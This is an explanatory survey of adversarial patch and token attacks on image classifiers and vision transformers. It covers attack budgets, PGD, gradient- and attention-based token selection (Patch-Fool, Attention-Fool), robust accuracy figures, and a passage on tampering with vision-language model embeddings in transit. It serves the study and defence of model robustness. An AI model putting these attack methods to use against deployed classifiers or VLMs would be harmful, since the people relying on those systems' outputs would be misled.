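# Adversarial patch and token attacks on image classifiers: attack budgets and robust accuracy

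## What does it mean to attack an image classifier with a limited budget?

An adversarial patch attack makes an image classifier give a wrong answer by replacing a small region of the image. A token attack changes a few cells in a fixed grid, where each cell is usually a square of 16 by 16 pixels. In both cases the attacker may use any colours inside the chosen region, but the attacker's budget limits how much of the image may change. Without a budget, the attacker could replace a photograph of a dog with one of a toaster, and the classifier would be correct to answer "toaster".

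### The classifier and its gradient

An image classifier maps the pixel values of an image to a score for each label on a fixed list. ImageNet, the photograph collection used in most experiments on these attacks, has 1,000 labels. A typical input is a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the classifier receives 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, which software usually scales to between 0 and 1. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. The classifier's answer is the label with the highest probability.

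A loss function measures how wrong that answer is. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. Training uses the gradient of the loss to adjust the network's internal parameters so that the loss falls over many images. The gradient is a list of numbers showing how fast the loss would rise if each parameter increased slightly. An attacker can instead hold the parameters fixed, take the gradient with respect to the 150,528 pixel values, and change the pixels to raise the loss.

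Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that this kind of search could find a change that people can hardly perceive but that makes a network misclassify an image. The same change could also fool a second network trained on different data. An image altered in this way is called an adversarial example. The definition has barely changed since then. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes a natural-looking input, made by a small, well-crafted change to a real one (such as a picture of a panda), for which the network gives the wrong output. The attack is untargeted if any wrong label will do and targeted if the attacker wants a particular one.

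Why should tiny changes matter so much? Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave an answer that needs only addition. Suppose a label's score were a plain weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average size m. If the attacker moves every value by ε in whichever direction raises the score, the score rises by εmn. Digital images commonly store each value in 256 steps, so the smallest possible change is 1/255. On a 224 by 224 image that smallest change, applied everywhere, moves the score by 150,528/255, or about 590 times m. Real networks are not weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the effect to carry over. Their fast gradient sign method takes one step based on that idea:

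$$\tilde{x} = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $L$ is the loss and $\nabla_x L$ is its gradient with respect to the pixels. The attack uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so every pixel value changes by exactly ε. In the paper's demonstration, a step of ε = 0.007 was enough to change the prediction of GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier of the time.

### What the attacker knows

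Computing that gradient requires access to the network itself. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture, training data and any defences. A black-box attacker has little or no such knowledge and may only be able to submit images and look at the results. Some black-box attacks estimate a gradient from the model's confidence scores, while others use only the predicted label. An attacker can also build the adversarial example on a substitute model and hope that it transfers to the target. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge and might know the architecture but not the parameters.

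The white-box assumption favours the attacker, but NIST justifies it as a way to test a system against the worst case. Researchers studying very small budgets also have a practical reason to make it. In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021) set black-box attacks aside because they very rarely fooled the models when only a single grid cell could change. White-box access remains the norm. *STRAP-ViT* (Chattopadhyay, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a defence against patches, assumes an attacker who knows the network completely and can rewrite a bounded region, for example at most 5% of the image.

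### Small changes everywhere: the norm ball and PGD

Most work on adversarial examples limits how much an image may change overall but lets every pixel change at once. The allowed images form a norm ball, which is the set of all images within a distance ε of the original. Under the l-infinity norm, the distance is the largest change to any single value. Under the l2 norm, it is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Changing every value of a 224 by 224 RGB image by 1/255 gives an l-infinity distance of 1/255 and an l2 distance of about 1.5.

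The standard way to search such a ball is projected gradient descent (PGD). *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made it the reference attack. For an l-infinity ball, PGD works as follows.

1. Start from a random image inside the ball.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels.
3. Move every value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
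4. Project back into the ball: if a value has drifted more than ε from its original, set it to the nearest allowed value. Clip anything below 0 or above 1 as well.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the loss stops rising, then perhaps begin again from another random start.

The name is slightly confusing, since the attacker climbs the loss. (Descending on the negative of the loss is the same thing.) One update, written out, is

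$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)\big)$$

where Π stands for the projection in step 4.

PGD can get stuck because the loss has many peaks and the gradient only points up the nearest one. Mądry and colleagues checked how much this matters by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The runs ended at different images but at very similar losses, and they conjectured that no other method relying on gradients alone would do much better. This is decent evidence that getting stuck matters little for norm balls on MNIST and CIFAR10, the two collections of small images they used. It is weaker evidence for budgets that limit where the changes may go, because choosing 1 cell out of 196 is a discrete decision, with no small steps between cells for a gradient to follow.

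### Large changes in a few places

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, replaced part of the scene without trying to hide the attack. With their sticker on the table, a classifier that had identified a banana with 97% confidence classified the image as a toaster with 99% confidence. Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018), in *LaVAN*, wanted to find a network's blind spots rather than design a printed object, so they confined visible noise to a 42 by 42 pixel square near the corner of a 299 by 299 image. The square covered about 2% of the pixels and did not overlap the main object.

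Unlike a norm ball, the budget in these attacks limits which pixels can change but not how much they can change within the valid range. *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual rule that the attacker may choose any values between 0 and 1 inside a region but can't change anything outside it. The region can be one square of a given size or, as in *Adversarial Token Attacks on Vision Transformers* (Joshi, Jagatap and Hegde, 2021), a number of cells on a grid, where a K-token attack may rewrite up to K cells.

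PGD needs almost no change for this. Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) point out in *Give Me Your Attention* that "any value between 0 and 1" is the same as "within 0.5 of mid-grey", so the constraint is still an l-infinity ball, but a very large one that covers few pixels. Gu and colleagues fill the chosen cell with random noise and then raise the loss step by step, changing each value by 2/255 at a time for 10,000 iterations and leaving the pixels outside the cell unchanged.

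We can compare the two kinds of limit by treating a score as a weighted sum of the image's values. One 16 by 16 cell holds 768 values. If they all start at mid-grey, each can move by 0.5, so together they can shift the score by 768 × 0.5 = 384 times m. Changing every value in the image by the smallest possible step can shift it by 590 times m. In this crude model, then, an attacker who changes a single cell can shift the score by the same order of magnitude, but the change appears as one noisy square in an otherwise intact picture.

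### Tokens and attention

The grid of 16 by 16 pixel squares comes from the vision transformer, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) adapted from language models in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. The network first cuts the image into squares that do not overlap. An image of H by W pixels, cut into squares of side P, gives N = HW/P² squares. The 224 by 224 image gives 14 rows of 14, or 196 squares, each with 256 pixels and 768 values (three per pixel). Each square covers 0.51% of the image. Dosovitskiy and colleagues call these squares both patches and tokens. Token, a term from language processing, is safer here because patch is easily confused with the attacker's patch.

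| | Pixels | Values | Share of the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image (196 tokens) | 50,176 | 150,528 | 100% |
| One token | 256 | 768 | 0.51% |

The network multiplies a token's 768 values by a learned matrix to get a new list of numbers, the token's vector. It then adds a learned vector that depends on the token's position, since nothing else in the list would show where in the image the token had been. One extra vector, the class token, joins the other 196 but corresponds to no part of the image. After the last layer, the network computes the label scores from the class token's vector alone, so the image can affect the scores only through that vector.

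It gets there by attention, the mechanism that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, built into a network for machine translation. In every attention layer, learned matrices turn each of the 197 vectors into a query, a key and a value. To update one token, the layer takes the dot product of that token's query with every key, including its own. This gives 197 scores. The layer divides them by a constant (the square root of the key's length), and softmax turns them into positive weights that add up to 1. The token's result is the weighted sum of all the values:

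$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Each layer computes attention several times in parallel, in heads with their own matrices, and combines the results. A small network then processes every vector separately. ViT-Base, the smallest model Dosovitskiy and colleagues described, has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

Because softmax uses an exponential, the weights quickly become lopsided as the scores diverge. If all 197 scores are equal, every token gets a weight of about 0.5%. If one score is higher than the others by 5, its token gets 43%, and a lead of 10 gives it 99%. This is useful when one part of the image matters most. *Patch-Fool* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) also treats the token as a natural unit of attack, comparable to a word that an attacker replaces in a sentence to mislead a language model. An attacker who rewrites one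 token controls one of the 196 image vectors at the input and leaves the other 195 unchanged. After one attention layer, that vector can have influenced all the others.

Convolutional networks, an older but still common design, spread information more slowly. Their layers slide small filters across the image, and each output depends only on the few neighbouring positions under the filter. Vaswani and colleagues note that a single convolutional layer cannot connect every pair of positions if its filter is narrower than its input, so combining information from distant parts of an image takes several layers. Dosovitskiy and colleagues list the assumptions built into every layer: nearby pixels are related, the image has two dimensions, and shifting a pattern shifts the layer's response to it. A vision transformer has to learn most of this from data. A convolutional network also has no token grid.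 When researchers run a token attack on a ResNet, the convolutional family they most often use for comparison, the token is just a 16 by 16 pixel square whose edges don't match any division in the network.

### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly. It is the starting point for measuring an attack's effect, so a model that already mislabels 20% of the images can lose at most 80 percentage points. Two models trained differently may also differ in robustness for reasons unrelated to their architecture. Gu and colleagues therefore retrained two ResNets with exactly the settings used for two small vision transformers of similar size, which gave each pair similar clean accuracy.

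Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly under the worst change the budget allows. An image counts as a failure if even one allowed change makes the classifier mislabel it. Nobody can check every allowed change, because even with a budget of one token, the 224 by 224 image has 196 places to attack and 256 to the power of 768 ways to fill each, for a total that is 1,852 digits long.

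Published figures therefore usually come from running a particular attack. *Filtered-ViT* (Khanal, Faid and Narayan, 2025) reports 79.8% clean accuracy on ImageNet for its defended transformer and 46.3% robust accuracy under four simultaneous patches, each covering 1% of the image. On a 224 by 224 image, the four patches together would cover roughly the area of eight tokens. The attack was a multi-patch version of LaVAN, so 46.3% is the share of images still classified correctly after that attack, and a stronger one could lower it. NIST describes a history of defences that looked good against fairly weak attackers and then failed against stronger ones.

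## How is a budget of pixels, patches or tokens defined?

Robust accuracy counts the images that survive the worst change a budget allows, so it has no definite value until someone has specified which altered images are allowed. The usual way is to define a set of permitted images around each original. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, a defence against patches, use a formula that covers most of the budgets in this field:

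$$\mathcal{A}_{\mathcal{R}}(x)=\{\, r\odot x+(1-r)\odot x' \;\mid\; r\in\mathcal{R}\,\}$$

Here $x$ is the original image and $x'$ is any valid image. The mask $r$ has a 0 or 1 for each pixel, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, so the result keeps the original pixel where $r$ is 1 and takes the pixel from $x'$ where $r$ is 0. The attacker chooses $x'$ freely but must choose $r$ from $\mathcal{R}$, a list of permitted regions. Budgets of pixels, patches and tokens differ only in this list. Each budget is an upper limit on what the attacker changes, because $x'$ may match $x$ in part of the region.

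### Pixels anywhere

For a sparse attack, the list contains every region of at most s pixels, wherever they lie. Deng, He and colleagues (2026), in *FocusBranch*, write the same set by counting the pixels that differ:

$$\mathcal{B}_0^{s}(x)=\{\,x' : |\{v : x'_v\neq x_v\}|\le s\,\}$$

where $x_v$ stands for all the colour values of pixel $v$. Mathematicians call such a count the l0 norm, so this set is an l0 ball. Budgets in current use are small: *USAD* (2026), which tests a method for detecting attacks, allows between 10 and 100 changed pixels. Even so, the number of ways to choose the pixels grows very fast. Deng and colleagues put it at about 2.4 trillion for 5 pixels of a 28 by 28 image.

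Some papers count colour values instead of pixels. A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels but 150,528 values, and Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse-RS*, warn that the resulting threat models are not directly comparable. An attacker with a budget of 50 pixels can change up to 150 values, while one with a budget of 50 values may have to change only one colour in each of 50 pixels. Using the same kind of attack, they raised the error rate of VGG, an ImageNet classifier, to 98.2% with 50 pixels and 92.8% with 50 values.

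The unit can also be larger than a pixel. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes element-wise sparsity (individual values), pixel-wise sparsity and group-wise sparsity, in which a group of neighbouring pixels counts as one unit. The attack can shift a region to wherever it does the most damage if groups may overlap; otherwise the image is divided into fixed cells, as in a token attack.

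### Whole tokens

Joshi and colleagues define the K-token attack by treating the image as a row of B blocks, $x=[x_1,\dots,x_B]$, each of size p. The attacker may change up to K of them:

$$\mathcal{T}_K(x)=\{\,x' : |\{b : x'_b\neq x_b\}|\le K\,\}$$

This is Deng and colleagues' formula with blocks in place of pixels. A sparse attack is the special case in which each block is one pixel. A 224 by 224 image with 16 by 16 tokens has B = 196 tokens of p = 256 pixels each, so an attacker who can change K tokens can change at most 256 × K pixels.

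With a budget of one token, there are 196 positions to attack. With two there are 196 × 195 / 2 = 19,110 pairs, and with four there are about 59.6 million sets. These numbers count only the positions, and for each set the attacker must also decide what to put in the tokens.

### One square patch

Chiang and colleagues define a patch attack by a list of permitted patches and a list of permitted locations. Their weaker attacker can place a square only in a corner of the image, while their stronger one can place it anywhere. A square n pixels wide fits into an image m pixels wide in (m − n + 1)² positions, so a 16 by 16 patch that can go anywhere on a 224 by 224 image has 209² = 43,681 positions. A patch whose position is fixed in advance has only one. The adversarial frame, one of the attacks in *Sparse-RS*, also has a single permitted region, a border 2 pixels wide around the image, which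 the attacker rewrites. On a 224 by 224 image, that border has 1,776 pixels and runs through 52 tokens.

A patch that can go anywhere usually cuts across the token grid. Huang, Ma and Li (2021), in *PatchCensor*, give a simple upper limit: if tokens are P pixels wide, a patch W pixels wide touches at most ⌈W/P⌉ + 1 of them in each direction, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. A 16 by 16 patch can therefore touch 2 × 2 = 4 tokens and a 32 by 32 patch 3 × 3 = 9. (For some widths the rule is one too high. A 17-pixel patch never touches more than two tokens in a row.)

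A 16-pixel patch has 209 possible horizontal offsets, of which 14 line up with the token grid and 195 do not. The same counts apply vertically. Of the 43,681 possible positions, 196 therefore touch one token, 5,460 touch two, and 38,025 touch four. If the patch can be placed anywhere, 87% of its positions give the attacker partial control of four tokens instead of full control of one.

Most early work on transformers tested only the 196 positions aligned with the token grid. Gu and colleagues aligned their larger patches too, so their 32 by 32 patch covers exactly four tokens. Croce and Hein (2022), in *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*, added the 169 positions centred on a crossing of the grid lines, where the patch covers a quarter of each of four tokens. One model they tested was DeiT-S, a small vision transformer, trained on attacked images to make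 it more robust. It kept 24.7% accuracy under aligned patches and 22.5% under centred ones. When the attacker could use whichever placement worked for a given image, accuracy fell to 21.4%, because some images survived one kind of placement but not the other. These 365 positions are less than 1% of those available to a 16 by 16 patch that can go anywhere, so 21.4% is only an upper bound on accuracy against such a patch.

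### Adding a cap on each pixel

The budgets described so far let the attacker set the changed pixels to any valid value. A mixed-norm attack also limits how much each value can change. In Joshi and colleagues' version, the attacker may change up to K tokens, and each value in them by at most ε, so the attacked image must also stay within the l-infinity ball of radius ε around the original.

Fu and colleagues limit their one-token attack in two variants. The sparse variant caps the number of entries the attacker may change within the token, and the mild variant caps the l2 or l-infinity norm of the whole change.

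Nakagawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Verification against Adversarial Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation*, apply the cap to each group instead of each pixel. They divide the image into non-overlapping groups, and the attacker may change k of them, each by an l2 distance of at most ε. If the groups are tokens and ε is large enough to allow every valid value, this is the same as the K-token attack. Nakagawa and colleagues prove that all permitted images lie inside an l2 ball of radius kε, which lets them apply existing proof methods for norm balls. A smaller radius of √k × ε is enough, because the squared distances of non-overlapping groups add up. For four groups, that is 2ε instead of 4ε.

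### Which budgets contain which

The table compares the main budgets for a 224 by 224 image with 16 by 16 tokens. The last column gives the smallest K for which a K-token attacker could make every change the budget allows.

| Budget | Choices of where to attack | Pixels | Smallest K that contains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 196 | 256 | 1 |
| 2 tokens | 19,110 | 512 | 2 |
| 4 tokens | 59,626,385 | 1,024 | 4 |
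| Aligned 32 by 32 patch | 169 | 1,024 | 4 |
| Free 16 by 16 patch | 43,681 | 256 | 4 |
| Free 32 by 32 patch | 37,249 | 1,024 | 9 |
| 256 pixels anywhere | a number with 697 digits | 256 | 196 |

Every token or patch budget is a special case of a sparse attack on the same number of pixels, a point *PatchDEMUX* (2025), a defence for classifiers that give an image several labels, makes about patches. But a sparse attack on 256 pixels could change at least one pixel in each of the 196 tokens, which would require a budget of all 196 tokens. Token and patch budgets also differ from each other. Four tokens contain 1,024 pixels, as many as a 32 by 32 patch, but only 169 of the 59.6 million possible sets of four tokens form a square. A single square patch could include two tokens in opposite corners of the image only if it covered the whole image.

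If budget A lies inside budget B, any successful attack within A is also a successful attack within B, and any proof of safety against B also holds for A. For example, Chiang and colleagues point out that a guarantee against square patches covers patches of any other shape that fit inside the square. True robust accuracy therefore cannot be higher under the larger budget.

Published figures can break that rule because an attack may fail to find a perturbation that works. Joshi and colleagues compared a sparse attack with a token attack on the same share of pixels, about 0.5%. The sparse attack did more damage to most of their models, as expected. ResNet-101, for example, kept 23.6% accuracy under the sparse attack and 49.5% under the token attack. But ViT-384, a transformer that takes 384 by 384 images, kept 3.3% under the sparse attack and only 1.3% under the token attack, a difference of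 about six of the 300 test images. If the two budgets matched exactly, the sparse attack's search missed a successful perturbation for at least those six images.

### How large is a one-token change?

Token budgets and norm balls limit different things, but we can measure both in l2 distance. A token has 768 values, and changing them all from 0 to 1 moves the image by √768, or about 27.7. Few real tokens are pure black or white. The attacker has the least room with a uniform mid-grey token, where each value can move by at most 0.5 and the maximum distance is about 13.9.

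An l-infinity budget of 8/255 lets each of an image's 150,528 values change by up to 8/255, so the l2 norm of the perturbation is at most √150,528 × 8/255, or about 12.2. *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (2026) uses this budget for most of its l-infinity attacks and a radius of 1.0 for its l2 attack. Croce and Hein test 4/255 for l-infinity, 2 for l2 and 100 pixels for sparse attacks.

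| Budget | Largest possible l2 distance |
|---|---|
| 4 tokens, any values | 55.4 |
| 1 token, any values | 27.7 |
| 100 pixels, any values | 17.3 |
| Every value, up to 8/255 | 12.2 |
| Every value, up to 4/255 | 6.1 |
| l2 ball, as used by Croce and Hein | 2 |
| 1 token, each value up to 1/255 | 0.11 |

By this measure, an attacker can move any token in any image further than an 8/255 attack can move the whole image. The token attack is not necessarily stronger, because the comparison depends on how the changes are measured. In the crude model from the previous section, a score is a weighted sum of the values with average weight m, so the shift in the score depends on the sum of the changes, not the sum of their squares. An 8/255 change to every value could shift the score by about 4,700 times m, while completely rewriting one token could shift it by at most 768 times m.

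Neither an l-infinity ball nor a pixel, patch or token budget contains the other. An image in which every pixel has moved by 8/255 has changes in all 196 tokens, so it is outside every smaller token budget. An image in which one pixel has gone from black to white is outside the 8/255 ball. A proof of robustness for one kind of budget therefore does not cover most of the images allowed by the other. An l2 ball needs a radius of 27.7 to contain every one-token change, but it would then also contain images in which every value had moved by 1/14, or about 18/255, which is more than twice the usual l-infinity budget. An l2 ball of radius 1.0 would allow an attacker who changed only one token to move each of its values by only about 9/255.

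### What else a full statement has to fix

The claim "robust to one token" leaves out part of the threat model. *Sparse-RS* divides a threat model into the attacker's goal, the attacker's knowledge and the set of permitted changes. For a token attack, that set depends on several choices besides the number of tokens, K.

The share of an image that a token budget covers depends on the size of the tokens relative to the image. One 16 by 16 pixel token covers 0.51% of a 224 by 224 image but only 0.17% of a 384 by 384 image, which has 576 tokens. Joshi and colleagues compensated by allowing three tokens on the larger image for every one on the smaller. With 32 by 32 tokens, a 224 by 224 image would have 49 tokens, each covering 2% of the image.

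Who chooses the patch's position matters as much. The attacker might choose it separately for each image, or the researcher might fix it, draw it at random or restrict it to the corners. Assumptions about what the defender knows also vary. Xiang and colleagues, like Huang and colleagues, assume that the defender knows an upper limit on the patch's size. *Concept-Based Masking* (2025) treats the size as unknown and assumes only that the patch is much smaller than the image. This may be closer to what a real defender knows, but computing robust accuracy still requires choosing a size.

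A budget also defines which values the changed pixels may take. Fu and colleagues' formula adds an arbitrary table of real numbers to the chosen token, so it needs a separate rule to keep the result within the range of a real image. An ordinary image file can store only 256 levels per colour between 0 and 1. Heshmati and colleagues round their finished attack to those levels. An attack that works only with the values in between would fail once someone saved the picture.

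An attacker may aim for any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack). Targeted attacks are harder, and *Sparse-RS* allows them larger image-specific patches, 40 by 40 pixels instead of 20 by 20. The budget can also depend on what the attacker knows. The attacks in *Sparse-RS* use only the classifier's scores, so Croce and colleagues also cap the number of images the attacker may submit, at 10,000 for the smaller patches and 50,000 for the larger. An attacker may also have to use one universal patch for many images. In *Sparse-RS*, such a patch has to work on new images at random positions, which is much harder than finding a new patch for each image.

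A complete budget might allow an attacker with full knowledge of the network to change any one of the 196 aligned 16 by 16 cells in a 224 by 224 image. The attacker may choose a different cell for each image and use any of the 256 levels for each colour, and succeeds if the network outputs any wrong label. Changing any of these conditions can change the robust accuracy.

### Changing the pixels or changing the embedding

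"Token" can mean either a square of pixels, as in all the budgets above, or the vector that the network computes from that square, which Chattopadhyay and colleagues call its embedding. An attacker who rewrites the pixels can produce only embeddings that some valid square of pixels would give, while one who can write into the network's memory can set the embedding to anything, including values that no picture could produce. At this first stage, changing K embeddings can therefore achieve anything that changing the pixels of K tokens can.

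*Vision Token Manipulation Attacks on Cloud-Edge Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) limits how many image embeddings an attacker may alter. A large vision-language model takes an image and a question and answers in text. To save computation, a small device near the user can process the image and send the resulting embeddings to a server, which runs the language part of the model. The attacker can alter data on the connection between them, but may change at most ρL of the image's L embeddings, where ρ is a fraction chosen in advance. The number of embeddings and the length of each must stay the same, or the server will fail to process them. The attacker has no access to either part of the model and aims only to change the answer, not to obtain a particular one.

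Zhang and colleagues set ρ to 10%. Their most damaging simple method picks embeddings at random and reverses the sign of every number in them. This reduced Qwen2.5-VL-72B's accuracy on MMBench, a set of questions about images, from 88.4% to 0.2%. Under the same attack, InternVL3.5-38B's accuracy fell only from 87.0% to 86.5%, so the damage a 10% budget allows depends heavily on the model.

We also can't translate this 10% into a share of the picture, because the device's attention layers have already mixed information from different parts of the image by the time it sends the embeddings. At this stage, neither a budget counted in image cells nor one counted in embeddings contains the other. An attacker who rewrote a single 16 by 16 cell of the image, which counts as one token in pixels, could alter far more than 10% of the embeddings and so exceed Zhang and colleagues' budget. Conversely,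 there may be no image that would make the device send a tenth of its embeddings with their signs reversed and the rest unchanged.

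## How does an attack choose the tokens and their new contents?

An attacker with a budget of K tokens has to decide which cells to change and what to put in them. Fu and colleagues write the one-token version as a single maximisation:

$$\max_{1\le p\le n,\;E}\; J(X+\mathbb{1}_p\odot E,\;y)$$

Here $X$ holds the image's n tokens, $y$ is the correct label and $J$ is the loss. $\mathbb{1}_p$ selects token $p$, so the change $E$ affects only that token. Gradient ascent can improve the token's 768 values but not the position $p$, because $p$ is discrete.

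The choice of token and the choice of contents also depend on each other. Fu and colleagues computed a change for the centre token of each of 128 images, then applied the same change to each of the other tokens. It did more damage to tokens near the centre than to distant ones. An attacker therefore can't optimise the contents first and then look for a position, or judge a position without optimising the contents for it.

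An attack that changes one token can try all 196 positions. At 250 gradient steps per position, the number Fu and colleagues use, this takes 49,000 steps per image. With the same number of steps for each combination, trying every pair of positions takes 4.8 million steps per image, and trying every set of four takes about 15 billion.

PGD can't easily get around this, because the set of images within a token budget isn't convex. Suppose one altered image has a change only in the first token and another has a change only in the second. Both are within a one-token budget, but their average has changes in two tokens and is outside it. In a norm ball, which is convex, the average of two allowed images is always allowed. *Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024) attributes PGD's usual failure to find strong sparse attacks efficiently to this lack of convexity.

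### Ranking tokens by their gradient

Joshi and colleagues choose the positions first, with a single gradient computation, and then leave them fixed.

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value of the original image.
2. Score each token by the length of its part of the gradient.
3. Keep the K tokens with the highest scores.
4. Add the gradient to the pixel values of those tokens, recompute it and repeat until the label changes or the steps run out.
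5. In a mixed-norm attack, also project each value back to within ε of its original after every step.

The score of token $b$ is

$$S(x_b)=\sqrt{\sum_{x_i\in x_b}\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right|^2}$$

Joshi and colleagues run the attack with one token, then two, and so on up to 40, to find the fewest that will change a label.

A token's score measures how fast the loss would rise if the attacker moved that token a very small l2 distance in the best direction, so it ranks tokens correctly for tiny changes. But a K-token attacker can make very large changes, and the slope at the original image may be a poor guide to the loss far from it. The ranking also treats tokens separately, so two tokens that show the same detail that helps the classifier may both score highly, even though changing the second adds little.

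### Ranking tokens by attention

Patch-Fool, the attack that Fu and colleagues designed for transformers, looks at how much attention each token receives. For layer $l$, the score of token $j$ is

$$s_j^{(l)}=\sum_{h,i} a_j^{(l,h,i)}$$

where $a_j^{(l,h,i)}$ is the weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$ in head $h$. In a model with 12 heads and 197 tokens (including the class token), each token gives out a total weight of 1 in every head. The average score is therefore 12, and a token that received all the attention would score 12 × 197 = 2,364. Patch-Fool attacks the image token with the highest score, or the top few if the budget is larger.

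By default, the attack uses the scores from layer 5. In later layers, each vector already contains information from many parts of the image, so a high score no longer clearly identifies one square of pixels. Fu and colleagues found that early layers generally gave better guidance than late ones, but their results give little reason to prefer layer 5 in particular. On DeiT-B, a transformer with the same 12 layers and 12 heads as ViT-Base, accuracy was 21.03% when the attack chose the token by layer 5 and 21.27% when it used layer 1, a difference of about six images out of 2,500.

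They also compared choosing the token by attention with two simpler methods, choosing it at random and choosing it by the average size of the gradient in each token. To isolate the effect of position, they optimised the contents with cross-entropy alone in every case. The table gives robust accuracy on 2,500 ImageNet images after a one-token attack. The attention method doesn't apply to the ResNets, which have no attention scores.

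| Model | Random token | Largest gradient | Most attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti | 5.21% | 6.49% | 4.01% |
| DeiT-S | 7.41% | 11.70% | 6.25% |
| DeiT-B | 24.76% | 24.67% | 22.12% |
| ResNet-50 | 31.57% | 24.00% | n/a |
| ResNet-152 | 32.09% | 22.64% | n/a |

Choosing the token by attention worked best on all three transformers, but it beat a random choice by at most 2.64 points. Choosing by gradient did worse than random on the two smaller transformers. This is a reason for caution about the method of Joshi and colleagues, whose score differs only in using the root of the gradient's summed squares instead of its average size. On the ResNets, choosing a cell by gradient lowered accuracy by 8 to 9 points more than choosing one at random.

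Even the 2.64-point effect on DeiT-B is a little uncertain. The layer comparison gives 21.03% for layer 5, while the table above gives 22.12% for what appears to be the same setting, and a discrepancy of about one point is large relative to the effect. With two tokens, position mattered less (2.22% for random tokens and 1.32% for attention), and with four, every method left 0.04% robust accuracy.

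### Adding attention to the loss

Once Patch-Fool has chosen a token, it also tries to draw more attention to it. The loss becomes

$$J=J_{\mathrm{CE}}+\alpha\sum_l J^{(l)}_{\mathrm{ATTN}},\qquad J^{(l)}_{\mathrm{ATTN}}=\sum_{h,i}a_p^{(l,h,i)}$$

where $J_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is cross-entropy and $\alpha$ is 0.002. The attention term for a layer is the same score as before, now for the attacked token $p$, and the attack maximises it in every layer at once.

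The two goals can conflict. A change that increases attention may also make the correct label more likely, since the attention might go to something that supports that label. Patch-Fool handles this with PCGrad, a technique from multi-task learning. If the attention gradient has a negative dot product with the cross-entropy gradient, the attack removes the part that points against the cross-entropy gradient and keeps the rest. For example, if the cross-entropy gradient is (1, 0) and the attention gradient is (−2, 1), the attack changes the attention gradient to (0, 1). It then updates the pixels for 250 iterations with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size to each value. The step size starts at 0.2 and shrinks by 5% every 10 iterations.

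The attention term helped only with this correction. On DeiT-B with one token, cross-entropy alone left 22.12% accuracy. Adding the attention term with the correction lowered accuracy to 18.95%, but simply summing the two losses raised it to 63.46%. Fu and colleagues attribute that failure to poor convergence, which the size of the attention term could plausibly explain. If the token received all the attention in all 12 layers, the term would reach 12 × 2,364 × 0.002, or about 57. Cross-entropy is only 4.6 when the correct label's probability has fallen to 1%, so an attack that maximises the plain sum can gain far more from attention than from changing the prediction.

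Patch-Fool's use of attention accounts for about a tenth of the accuracy drop it causes on DeiT-B. The full method lowers the model's accuracy by 63 points from a clean accuracy of 81.9%. Choosing a token at random and optimising its contents by gradient ascent on cross-entropy alone lowers it by 57 points.

### Why Attention-Fool acts before the softmax

Lovisotto and colleagues argue that Patch-Fool is wrong to measure attention after softmax has turned the scores into weights. Their own attack, Attention-Fool, is also meant to direct attention to the attacker's token, but its loss uses the scores before softmax.

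The argument starts with the gradient of an attention head. The head's output is $A(X)\,X\,W_V$: the attention weights $A(X)$, which themselves depend on the input $X$, times the values $XW_V$. By the product rule, the gradient has two parts:

$$\big[(\nabla_X A(X))\,X+A(X)\,1_X\big]W_V$$

Here $1_X$ is a matrix of ones. The first part is the effect of changing the weights, and the second is the effect of changing the values while the weights stay the same. Lovisotto and colleagues measured the ratio of the first part to the second in several ViT and DeiT models. In the first six layers, the median ratio on a sample image was between 0.027 and 0.066, so the first part was typically about 20 times smaller. PGD therefore behaves almost as if the attention weights were constant, and mostly optimizes what the attacked token passes on to the others rather than how much they attend to it.

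The imbalance varies by layer and model. In the last layer, the ratio averaged over 100 images was 0.469 for ViT-S, meaning the first part was about half the size of the second, and 0.104 for DeiT-B. But a gradient must pass back through every layer to reach the pixels, including the early layers, where the imbalance is greatest.

Softmax causes this because a token's weight hardly changes with its score when the weight is close to 0 or 1. A weight $a$ changes at a rate of $a(1-a)$ as the token's score rises. This rate is 0.25 for a weight of 0.5 but only about 0.01 for a weight of 0.99.

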